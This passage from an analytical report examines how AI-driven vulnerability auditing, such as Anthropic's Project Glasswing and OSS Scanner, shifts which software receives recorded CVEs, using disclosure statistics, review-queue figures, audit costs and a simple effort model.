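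Those people are at greater risk than before. Google attributes most of the growth in attacks to flaws that were already public, and suggests that attackers may be using AI to study fixes and announcements. Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. Google described such attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

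## Which software does AI auditing reach?

AI auditing can change which programs have the most recorded vulnerabilities only if it adds more records for some programs than for others. People choose which programs AI agents search, and so far the deepest searches have gone to widely used software. Lighter searches have covered much more software, but many of the flaws they find are never recorded because too few people have time to check and fix them.

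### Large vendors went first

Anthropic gave outside organizations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. They could use the model to find flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organizations it didn't name, and on 2 June added about 150 more in over 15 countries.

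*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) estimates the effect of this access by comparing the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese vendors. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from its models, so the Chinese vendors' disclosures roughly indicate what would have happened without Mythos. Disclosures by the 13 firms with access more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese vendors. Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random, which could bias the comparison. The Chinese vendors also had weaker AI models of their own, so the estimate is for Mythos rather than for AI in general.

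The Chinese group's disclosures showed no comparable rise, even though the group includes Huawei and Lenovo, whose products are also very widely used. Wide use alone therefore wasn't enough to get a vendor this kind of audit.

The table divides Mosk's totals by the number of months in each period as a simple measure of how concentrated the records are.

| | Vulnerabilities a month, January 2024 to March 2026 | Vulnerabilities a month, April to October 2026 | Change |
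|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 Glasswing firms | 342 | 1,731 | 5.1 times |
| All other vendors and projects | 3,506 | 8,727 | 2.5 times |
| Share belonging to the 13 firms | 8.9% | 16.5% | |

The number of records grew everywhere, but it grew twice as fast at 13 very large organizations, whose share of records nearly doubled. The true gap in growth is probably wider, because GitHub renumbered old advisories, which inflated the second row.

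*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the CVE catalogue. From January to October 2026, vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as in the same months of 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew only 1.6-fold, although they had been growing faster since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

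Google Chrome is an extreme case. Cyber Daily reported that it had 194 CVE records in all of 2025 and 378 by mid-May 2026. By the end of June it had 1,584. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) explains the increase as "likely some combination of Mythos and Google's own AI models", though Google had not confirmed which tools it used.

Glasswing also changed where people without access to Mythos looked for flaws. Mosk followed outside researchers, most of whom work alone and earn money from bounties. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, while their reports on other companies' software rose to about 2.5 times the earlier number. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month. If a company's own agents find the easy flaws first, an outsider earns more elsewhere.

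This displacement spreads human effort to software that the strongest models haven't examined. That software isn't necessarily obscure, since "other vendors" includes many large companies.

### Where outsiders point their agents

People outside the big vendors often choose famous targets too. PHP runs on an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to the same article. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

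Lbath and colleagues report that three parties sent in the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and that attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Earlier studies found that outsiders rediscover only about 6% to 20% of known flaws in a year. The PHP flaw is a single case, but three reports in six weeks are what we would expect if many people were running similar models on the same popular code.

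Researchers who build auditing tools have another reason to choose well-known programs, because a flaw in one impresses readers. *Argus* (2026), a study of an AI tool that works alongside static analysis, evaluated the tool on projects with tens of thousands of GitHub stars and reported the CVE numbers obtained for its findings. To estimate how many flaws typical software has, a tester would instead choose projects at random.

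AISLE, the company that found 35 of curl's published flaws, has more varied targets. *HoF-Bench* (2026) collects its discoveries from projects where at least five could be examined together. Four of the eight projects are internet infrastructure written in C: OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server. The other four are OpenEMR (medical records), WeKan (a task board), FOGProject (copying disk images to computers on a network) and pearweb (the software behind an older PHP package site). None of these four is widely known, but people rely on them, and a flaw in a medical records system can be serious even if few clinics use it.

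The widest search reached much less popular software. By March 2026, agents from TitanCA, a joint project of Singapore Management University and the government agency GovTech Singapore, had analysed code from more than 127,000 GitHub repositories (Zhang, 2026). The project found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 118 of which led to CVE records.

That is one vulnerability for every 626 repositories. By November, Anthropic had reported an average of 7.5 findings to each project it contacted. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's average leaves out projects where it found nothing to report, and many of the 127,000 repositories are probably tiny. Still, the projects Anthropic contacted are unlikely to have thousands of times as many flaws as the typical repository. Much of the difference must come from how thoroughly each system searched, so the number of repositories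 scanned is a poor measure of how much auditing each one received.

### How far the surge has spread

The fourfold increase in reports on GitHub early in 2026 was spread across many projects. The number of projects receiving reports more than doubled, and according to Cyber Daily, no single project received more than about 7% of the reports. The average number of reports per affected project therefore less than doubled, and much of the growth came from projects that had received none in the previous quarter.

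GitHub didn't say how popular those newly reported projects were. The distribution was also still very uneven, since one project had a seven per cent share on a platform with millions of projects.

The number of people finding flaws continued to grow through the autumn. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders named in CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People or organizations never credited before received 70% of the credits. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, but the change is large and reverses a trend.

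More people looking for vulnerabilities won't necessarily examine a wider range of software, because thousands of newcomers could all be scanning the same few hundred famous projects. The best direct evidence comes from *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), which examined 120,918 bug reports in open-source projects, identified 3,000 that involved AI, and counted how many projects received at least one of those.

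| Year | Reports involving AI | Projects receiving them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 292 | 55 |
| 2025 | 769 | 87 |
| 2026 (to September) | 1,939 | 99 |

In 2026 alone, 99 of the 101 projects that had ever received a bug report made with AI received one, and the reports were less concentrated in a few projects than before. These reports cover bugs of every kind, not only vulnerabilities, and in five-sixths of the 3,000 cases a person had met the problem first and used AI to help report it. Reports of bugs that AI itself discovered rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. The count covers only the sampled projects, so it can't be used to tell whether AI reports reach others, such as those with one star and one developer.

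The increase in the CVE catalogue was less evenly spread. Lbath and colleagues found that six issuers accounted for two-thirds of the year's increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. The last four assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, nearly all of which are very widely used. GitHub and VulnCheck assign them to flaws in many other people's software, so their part of the increase could be spread over thousands of projects. It also includes the old flaws they numbered early in the year. The increase extended beyond these six, to about two-thirds of the largest issuers.

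These measures suggest that more programs now receive some AI attention and that the biggest vendors account for a larger share of records than before.

### Who qualifies for OSS Scanner

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, the service that sent curl 45 findings in one email, on 8 October 2026. It is free, but maintainers have to apply. Enrolled projects get the model's reports as soon as a scan finishes, without human review. Anthropic also scans open-source projects that haven't applied. It has an outside security firm check some of the findings from those scans before reporting them, and sends others straight to maintainers.

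According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the company selects projects much as Google does for OSS-Fuzz. Google looks for established projects with a critical effect on infrastructure or users' security, and considers whether strangers can send them input and how many users and other projects depend on them. Anthropic also considers a project's age, how often its developers update it, and its stars, forks, usage statistics and criticality score. The Open Source Security Foundation calculates this score to estimate a project's importance from measures such as the number of contributors, commits and dependents.

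Nearly all of these criteria favour popular or busy projects, which also tended to have more recorded vulnerabilities in the Maven study, before AI auditing was common. OSS Scanner therefore adds more searching to the kind of project that people had already searched most. This is a sensible way to protect the most users, but it will strengthen the link between popularity and recorded vulnerabilities even if popular projects have no more flaws than others.

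New projects usually don't qualify. Most of the Model Context Protocol servers in Kraishan's census were new and had few stars, so they presumably wouldn't qualify.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that once a project is admitted, how often it is rescanned will depend partly on how widely people use it. Each run of an agent may look in different places, so a project that is scanned more often will tend to have more of its flaws found.

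Before the launch, Anthropic had penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses, assess 97 findings from an early version of the scanner. The findings covered 48 projects, and Claude had rated every finding high or critical.

| Testers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's standard for reporting | 85 (88%) |
| Real, but duplicated a known issue or another finding | 11 (11%) |
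| Invalid | 1 (1%) |

That is far better than the scanner's result at curl, where maintainers confirmed five of 45 findings as vulnerabilities. But the trial covered only the most serious findings, while Claude had rated all but one of the curl findings as low severity. Testers also tend to check only whether a flaw is real, while maintainers consider whether it could matter to anyone. Only one of the 45 curl findings was completely wrong, so the scanner's reports were mostly accurate. It was much less reliable at judging the importance of what it found.

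### From 37,966 candidates to 733 advisories

Anthropic publishes a dashboard that tracks its findings in open-source software from discovery to advisory. The table gives the dashboard's figures for 2 November 2026, which cover findings by Mythos and other Claude models over the previous year.

| Stage | Findings | Share of an earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
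| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |
| CVE records and GitHub advisories | 733 | |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of 7.5 each. The six security firms that Anthropic pays to check findings had checked only 1,862 of them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings, and warns that these may include false positives. There were 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. The last row is larger than the number of patches because one finding may have both, and because an issuer can assign an identifier before developers release a fix.

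The 94.2% rate covers only findings that the firms had checked, and Anthropic counts as real both duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate is not a reliable estimate for all 37,966 candidates, because the firms look first at those that seem most serious.

In May the dashboard listed 1,596 reports to 281 projects. By November reports had grown 3.2-fold and projects 2.4-fold, so Anthropic was reaching more projects and finding more per project on average. The November total would have been higher, but Anthropic stopped counting many reported findings that turned out to duplicate others (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

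The published records fall on very few projects. The dashboard lists 95 public CVE records, which belong to 42 of the 680 projects.

| Project | What it is | Public CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL | Encryption library | 13 |
| FreeRDP | Remote-desktop software | 12 |
| LibreOffice | Office programs | 12 |
| Wireshark | Network analysis tool | 7 |
| 11 other projects | | 2 or 3 each |
| 27 other projects | | 1 each |

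Four projects have 46% of the records. The ranking has little to do with popularity, since the Linux kernel has two records and OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and nginx have one each. Most of wolfSSL's records came from a single campaign. Calif.io, a security firm that used Claude in a programme called Month of AI-Discovered Bugs, found eight of the 13, according to the credits VulnCheck lists for the early records. Similarly, tcpdump's 132 records from 2017 came from two batches.

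Even so, nearly all of the 42 projects are well established. WolfSSL is less famous than OpenSSL, but Anthropic says that billions of devices use it. Choosing projects for their importance mostly rules out obscure software. Within the chosen group, the number of records depends on which projects someone examined closely and which maintainers responded.

The list also omits some software that the models searched intensively. In April, VulnCheck counted 40 CVE records credited to Anthropic's researchers. Of these, 28 were for Firefox, but those records don't appear on the dashboard. The ranking could also change because 135 of the 230 CVE records are not public yet.

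### The review queue

Human review is now the bottleneck in Anthropic's process. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000 in six months. By 2 November there were almost 9,000 more candidates, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more. At 6,000 every six months, the security firms would need more than two and a half years to clear the 31,590 candidates still waiting, even if Claude found nothing else.

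Because the queue is so long, Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings. About three-quarters of the dashboard findings that the firms had assessed for severity were in those two categories. A moderate flaw in a small library may therefore wait for years, unless the project asks for unreviewed reports.

Confirmed findings then wait to be reported to maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed reports had gone out. Duplicates account for some of the difference, but Anthropic says it is also holding back many confirmed bugs for lack of capacity. It decides when to contact maintainers partly by how many reports they already have, so those with a large backlog may hear about a flaw later than those with time to spare.

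*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot project in which GitHub and Microsoft dealt with the same problem by filtering thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. That is an average of about 16 reports per project, which a small team can probably handle, but producing them took the work of two very large companies.

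### Maintainers' time

Reporting a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Lbath and colleagues compared how often maintainers fixed the flaws that several programmes reported to them.

| Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
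| syzbot, an automatic tester of the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Big Sleep's team sends a few carefully chosen reports, and OSS-Fuzz is already part of its projects' workflow. The other four programmes send reports in bulk. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the age, severity and validity of their reports, so how the reports are sent can't explain the whole difference. Many of Anthropic's reports may also be too recent for maintainers to have fixed.

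Syzbot is a useful comparison because it predates today's AI agents and reports bugs in the Linux kernel, one of the most widely used programs in the world. Kernel developers still fixed only a quarter of those bugs within 90 days. Even a popular project may not have enough people to deal with every report.

Some open-source projects now get hundreds of bug reports at once, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three a week and a less popular one about one a month, roughly a tenfold difference.

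Some of those reports are a complete waste of the maintainers' time. To test whether reporters were reading the code, the maintainer of Little CMS, a library for handling colour, added a comment that a certain passage could overflow. The passage was safe because other code had already checked the data. Within days, people reported a "high importance vulnerability" there, according to Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026). A reporter with an AI tool can send such a claim in a few minutes, but someone who understands the code has to work out why it's wrong.

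Accurate reports also take up maintainers' time. Of the 45 findings that OSS Scanner sent curl, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing, and 11 of those were still unfixed two weeks later. Daniel Stenberg released the reports to his team over several days to soften the impact. He found them far too long, and although many came with a suggested patch, maintainers usually had to write the fix themselves. The flaws were so minor that Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if this continued.

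AI can also help fix flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found public evidence that an AI agent had contributed to the fixes for 448 GitHub advisories in 183 projects. Including 21 less certain cases, such advisories made up 1% of the total in 2025 and between 6% and 10% in each month from July to September 2026. GitHub's reviewed advisories rose from at most 422 a month in 2025 to between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026, so open-source projects as a whole are handling far more flaws than they used to. Projects that have set up an AI agent to write fixes are probably the more active ones.

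The limits on people's time favour projects with paid staff. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Microsoft and Google suffer less from junk reports than open-source projects, which depend on volunteers. A large vendor can search its own code, check the results, fix them and issue CVE numbers without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic intends OSS Scanner for teams that already keep up with their serious reports, so a project that has fallen behind is a poor candidate, however many people use its software.

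Suppose AI agents search three programs equally thoroughly and find 20 real flaws in each. A large vendor fixes and records 18 of the flaws in its program. A popular project run by a few volunteers fixes and records five before they run out of time, and a small project whose only developer has lost interest records none. Judging by the records alone, the vendor's program would look by far the least safe.

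## What would happen to the link if auditing became cheap for all software?

The effect would depend on who received the extra auditing and who had time to record the flaws it found. The effort model, y = B(1 − e^(−λE)), can show how. Suppose three programs have 100 latent flaws each (B = 100) and λ is 0.2, so that one unit of effort finds about 18% of the flaws still hidden. Suppose also that people have searched the programs in proportion to their use, spending 1 unit of effort on a popular program, 0.1 on a middling one and 0.01 on an obscure one. The table shows how many flaws people would have found so far, and how many they would find in two possible futures. Fractional counts are averages over many such programs.

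| | Popular | Middling | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found so far | 18.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Case one: ten times the past effort | 86.5 | 18.1 | 2.0 |
| Newly found in case one | 68.3 | 16.1 | 1.8 |
| Case two: 10 more units for each program | 88.9 | 86.7 | 86.5 |
| Newly found in case two | 70.8 | 84.8 | 86.3 |

The three programs are equally flawed, but the popular one starts with nine times as many known flaws as the middling one.

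### Case one: more effort where there is already more

In case one, AI multiplies all auditing effort by ten, and the popular program still gets most of it. A tenfold increase is realistic for the best-placed organizations, since Anthropic reported in May 2026 that several Project Glasswing partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The gap between the popular and middling programs grows from 16 flaws to 68, but the ratio of their flaw counts falls from about 9 to about 5. The link therefore looks stronger if a study reports the gap and weaker if it reports the ratio. A rank correlation wouldn't change, because the programs stay in the same order.

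The ratio falls because the popular program is running out of undiscovered flaws. If effort grew tenfold again, searchers would find the last 13.5 flaws in the popular program, 68.3 in the moderately popular one and 16.1 in the obscure one. The moderately popular program would then have the most new records, although the popular program would still have the most in total.

### Case two: the same effort for every program

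In the second case, AI adds 10 units of effort to every program. The totals become almost equal, so the link nearly vanishes. The order stays the same, so a rank correlation for these three averages would still be 1. Among real programs, though, random variation would hide a difference of two flaws in 87.

The link reverses among the newly found flaws. The obscure program yields 86 new flaws and the popular one yields 71, because people had already found 18 of the popular program's flaws. Obscure software would look less safe in one year's records, but lifetime totals would show hardly any difference.

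Much less extra auditing would also weaken the link. If each program received one extra unit of auditing instead of ten, the known flaws would total 33.0, 19.7 and 18.3. The popular program would have 1.7 times as many known flaws as the middling one, down from nine times.

### Case three: found but not recorded

Suppose AI finds as many flaws as in case two, but the projects differ in what share of them they can confirm, fix and publish. The popular program's paid staff record 90% of the new findings, the moderately popular program's volunteers record 25%, and the obscure program's only developer records 5%.

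| | Popular | Middling | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly found | 70.8 | 84.8 | 86.3 |
| Newly recorded | 63.7 | 21.2 | 4.3 |
| All records, if every earlier flaw has one | 81.8 | 23.2 | 4.5 |
| Found but not recorded | 7.1 | 63.6 | 82.0 |

The link between wide use and vulnerability counts returns, even though every program received the same audit and the flaws are real. The obscure program is now in the most danger, because an AI agent has found 82 flaws in it that its users haven't heard about, and attackers with a similar agent could find many of them too.

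The popular program would have more new records even if the shares differed less. It has only about a fifth fewer new flaws than the others, so it is enough for its developers to record a share 1.25 times as large.

The shares in the example are invented, but real ones can be low. By May, according to Anthropic, maintainers had patched 97 (6%) of the 1,596 flaws it had reported to them. By November the share had reached 12%, and more fixes may follow. But Pogorelec notes that findings sent through OSS Scanner without human review have no mandatory 90-day deadline for publication, so a project that never deals with a finding may never publish it.

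Better reports would raise the share of vulnerabilities that get recorded. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that when a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify it right away. Someone still has to write, test and release the fix, and OpenSSL has had paid developers since Heartbleed.

### When programs differ in size

The three programs had the same number of flaws, but popular programs tend to be larger. Suppose instead that flaws are equally dense in all three, and that the popular program has ten times as much code as the obscure one and the middling program has three times as much.

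| | Popular | Middling | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent flaws | 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Found in case two, if effort grows with code size | 889 | 260 | 86 |
| Found in case two, if every program gets the same effort | 197 | 147 | 86 |
| Previous row as a share of latent flaws | 20% | 49% | 86% |

In the second row, the auditors put ten times as much effort into ten times as much code, and the number of records is proportional to program size. In the third row, every program gets the same amount of effort, so each unit of effort covers a smaller fraction of the larger programs (λ is 0.02 for the popular program and 0.067 for the middling one).

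Even with equal auditing, the popular program would have the most recorded flaws. If every program had the same audit budget, however, the popular program would have the fewest known flaws per line and the most hidden ones.

### New flaws and AI-written code

The formula also treats B as fixed. When developers keep adding flaws, the number found each year eventually matches the number added, as in the earlier depletion example. If every program received thorough audits indefinitely, the projects that add the most flaws, probably those that write the most code, would have the most new vulnerability records. Such projects are often popular, so some link between popularity and vulnerability records would remain.

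Uneven auditing would still affect how many flaws stay hidden. In the long run, a program has about a/(λE) hidden flaws, where a is the number added each year and E is now the effort per year. A popular program that adds 20 flaws a year and gets 10 units of effort would settle at about 10 hidden flaws. An obscure program that adds one a year and gets 0.01 units would accumulate them for centuries before leveling off at about 500.

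AI coding tools may be increasing the number of new flaws. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites GitHub's figure that more than 1.1 million public repositories adopted such tools between 2024 and 2025, and says people probably don't thoroughly review all the code the tools produce.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test by Wessling in which 45% of code samples written by AI models failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe's scan of 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI, 12.1% of which had at least one detectable weakness.

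Those two figures don't show whether people would have done better. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a scanner flagged 13,419 places in ChatGPT's Python code where an outsider might be able to run system commands, and 2,243 in Python code written by people. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found the widest gap in Java, where one model left debugging code switched on 17,533 times and people did so 1,948 times.

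These are scanner warnings, so they have the weaknesses already described, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Experiments with programmers have also produced conflicting results. Schreiber and Tippe describe one in which people using an AI assistant introduced more vulnerabilities and were more confident in their code, and another in which the assisted group wrote safer code.

The effect on the link depends on which programs the new code goes into. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, reported that one package registry was adding nearly 900 packages a day in 2026. That is about 330,000 a year, nearly as many as Packagist holds in total. Most of them will have few users and little auditing, so most of their flaws would stay hidden, and the gap between actual and recorded flaws would grow for little-used software.

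AI could also reduce the number of flaws in newly released code. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, expect defenders to use models like Mythos to fix bugs before new code ships. Projects that can afford to do this would have fewer new vulnerability records than expected for their size and activity.

### What one audit costs

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested automated auditing on a large scale. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real open-source projects. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organizers (86%) and 18 real ones.

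DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* shows that this is the cost of each successful result, such as a proof that a flaw exists or a patch for it, not the cost of auditing a project. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,800 per challenge and about $970 for each team's attempt. The total works out to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, including the cost of writing patches.

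The challenges were also easier to set up than most software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, report that every scored project came with fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to the code, and that the organizers excluded five challenges that lacked them from scoring. Few packages in a public registry are likely to have a harness. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines, and the size of the largest, Wireshark, caused trouble. One challenge based on it needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two teams' systems.

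Reported costs of AI code auditing in 2026 vary widely. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average of $0.089 per package to look for four kinds of flaw. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) gives $2.54 per project for a tool called RepoAudit, while *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) measured $172.77 for the same tool, 68 times as much. The difference is probably due in large part to larger projects, since the tool sometimes processed more than 225 million tokens (pieces of text) for a single project.

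Deep audits cost far more. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for just under $20,000, and several hundred times on the video library FFmpeg for about $10,000. The run that found OpenBSD's most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, paid $1.25 million for just over 60 security audits in 2025, or about $20,000 each.

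The cost per flaw also depends on whether the flaw is already known. *Antaeus* (2026) reports about $27 per flaw detected in a search of 35 repositories for known vulnerabilities. For new flaws, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the cost at a few thousand dollars per flaw worth acting on, close to the figure from DARPA's competition.

Cheap audits can still miss defects. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) tested audits of code that connects Rust programs to libraries in other languages. An audit cost about $10 with a commercial model and between $0.22 and $4.55 with an open one. With detailed guidance, three audits by the open model found a total of 25 defects that weren't already public, but only 10 appeared in all three. Without guidance, the same model's three audits had no defects in common.

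The commercial model found 26 defects, including 18 of the open model's 25. The fish-counting formula gives 25 × 26 / 18, or about 36 defects in total. The two models found 33 between them, which would leave about three, but the true number is probably higher because similar models tend to miss the same flaws. λ therefore depends on the model and its instructions as well as the program.

### How far down a registry would the money go?

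Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security. Suppose Anthropic spent it all on auditing Packagist's 381,993 packages, starting with the most popular.

| Cost per package | Cost of auditing all of Packagist | Packages covered by $35 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.089 | $34,000 | All |
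| $2.54 | $970,000 | All |
| $172.77 | $66 million | About 203,000 (53%) |
| $20,000 | $7.6 billion | 1,750 (0.5%) |

The middle rows probably overstate the cost, because most packages are smaller than the projects in those studies. *OpenAnt* (2026) also reports that filtering out irrelevant code before the model reads it cut the cost of analysis by more than 96%. But npm, the JavaScript repository, has roughly 3.6 million packages, and at $172.77 each, the fund would cover only about 6% of them.

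A light scan of every package is therefore affordable now, but deep audits could reach only the top of the list. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic committed $100 million in credits to the project. That would pay for about 5,000 audits like the one of OpenBSD.

Sponsors also have a good reason to audit the most widely used software first. The developer Simon Willison (2026) points out that everyone who uses an open-source library benefits from money spent on securing it, so the same spending helps more people when the library is popular.

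The likely result is a mixture of cases one and two, with deep audits for popular software and light scans for the rest. If the popular program in the example got 10 extra units and the others got one each, the totals would be 88.9, 19.7 and 18.3. The link would remain only as a large gap between popular software and everything else, with hardly any difference between middling and obscure programs.

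Checking the findings would probably cost more than producing them. If a thorough audit of Packagist yielded one candidate finding per package, the firms that work for Anthropic would need about 32 years to review them at their 2026 pace of roughly 12,000 a year. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants in 2026 to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects". That is at most about $60 each, enough to pay for a scan but not for anyone's time. Greg Kroah-Hartman said in the same announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem AI tools were causing for open-source security teams.

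The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes a scan of 230 of the foundation's repositories with Mythos 5, which took three days in August 2026. Beforehand, 75 of its project committees had signed up to describe which parts of their software mattered most and which inputs they didn't trust. Scans that used these descriptions cost about a fifth less. With equal budgets, projects that had time to prepare would therefore get somewhat more thorough audits.

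### Telling the three cases apart

The example assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, that AI effort works equally well on every program, and that one audit doesn't affect later ones. None of these assumptions fully holds in real audits, so the exact totals mean little. The patterns are more reliable, and they differ between the cases.

| | Case one | Case two | Case three |
|---|---|---|---|
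| Auditing effort | Much higher for popular programs | Equal | Equal |
| Flaws newly found by AI | Mostly in popular programs | Slightly more in obscure ones | Slightly more in obscure ones |
| New CVE records | Mostly for popular programs | Slightly more for obscure ones | Mostly for popular programs |

CVE records alone can't distinguish case one from case three, because popular programs get most of the new records in both. Researchers would also need to know how much auditing each project received, how many confirmed findings never got a record, and which projects had nothing to find. Anthropic has part of this information. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, but according to Anthropic, an entry names the project only after the private disclosure period ends. The ledger omits projects that Anthropic searched without finding anything.

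Apache's scan comes closer to a uniform check. If the foundation published the number of confirmed findings, size and downloads for all 230 repositories, including those with no findings, anyone could test whether the popular ones had more.

A better test would rank a registry's packages by downloads, pick 1,000 at random from each tenth, and run the same audit several times on each package. Auditing all 10,000 packages once would cost about $1.7 million at $172.77 an audit, or 5% of Anthropic's fund, and about $25,000 at $2.54. People would have to check a sample of the findings from every group, since false alarms may be more common in some groups than in others. They could also trace when each flaw entered the code, as Beale did for the Linux kernel, to separate old flaws from new ones that developers and their AI tools are still adding.
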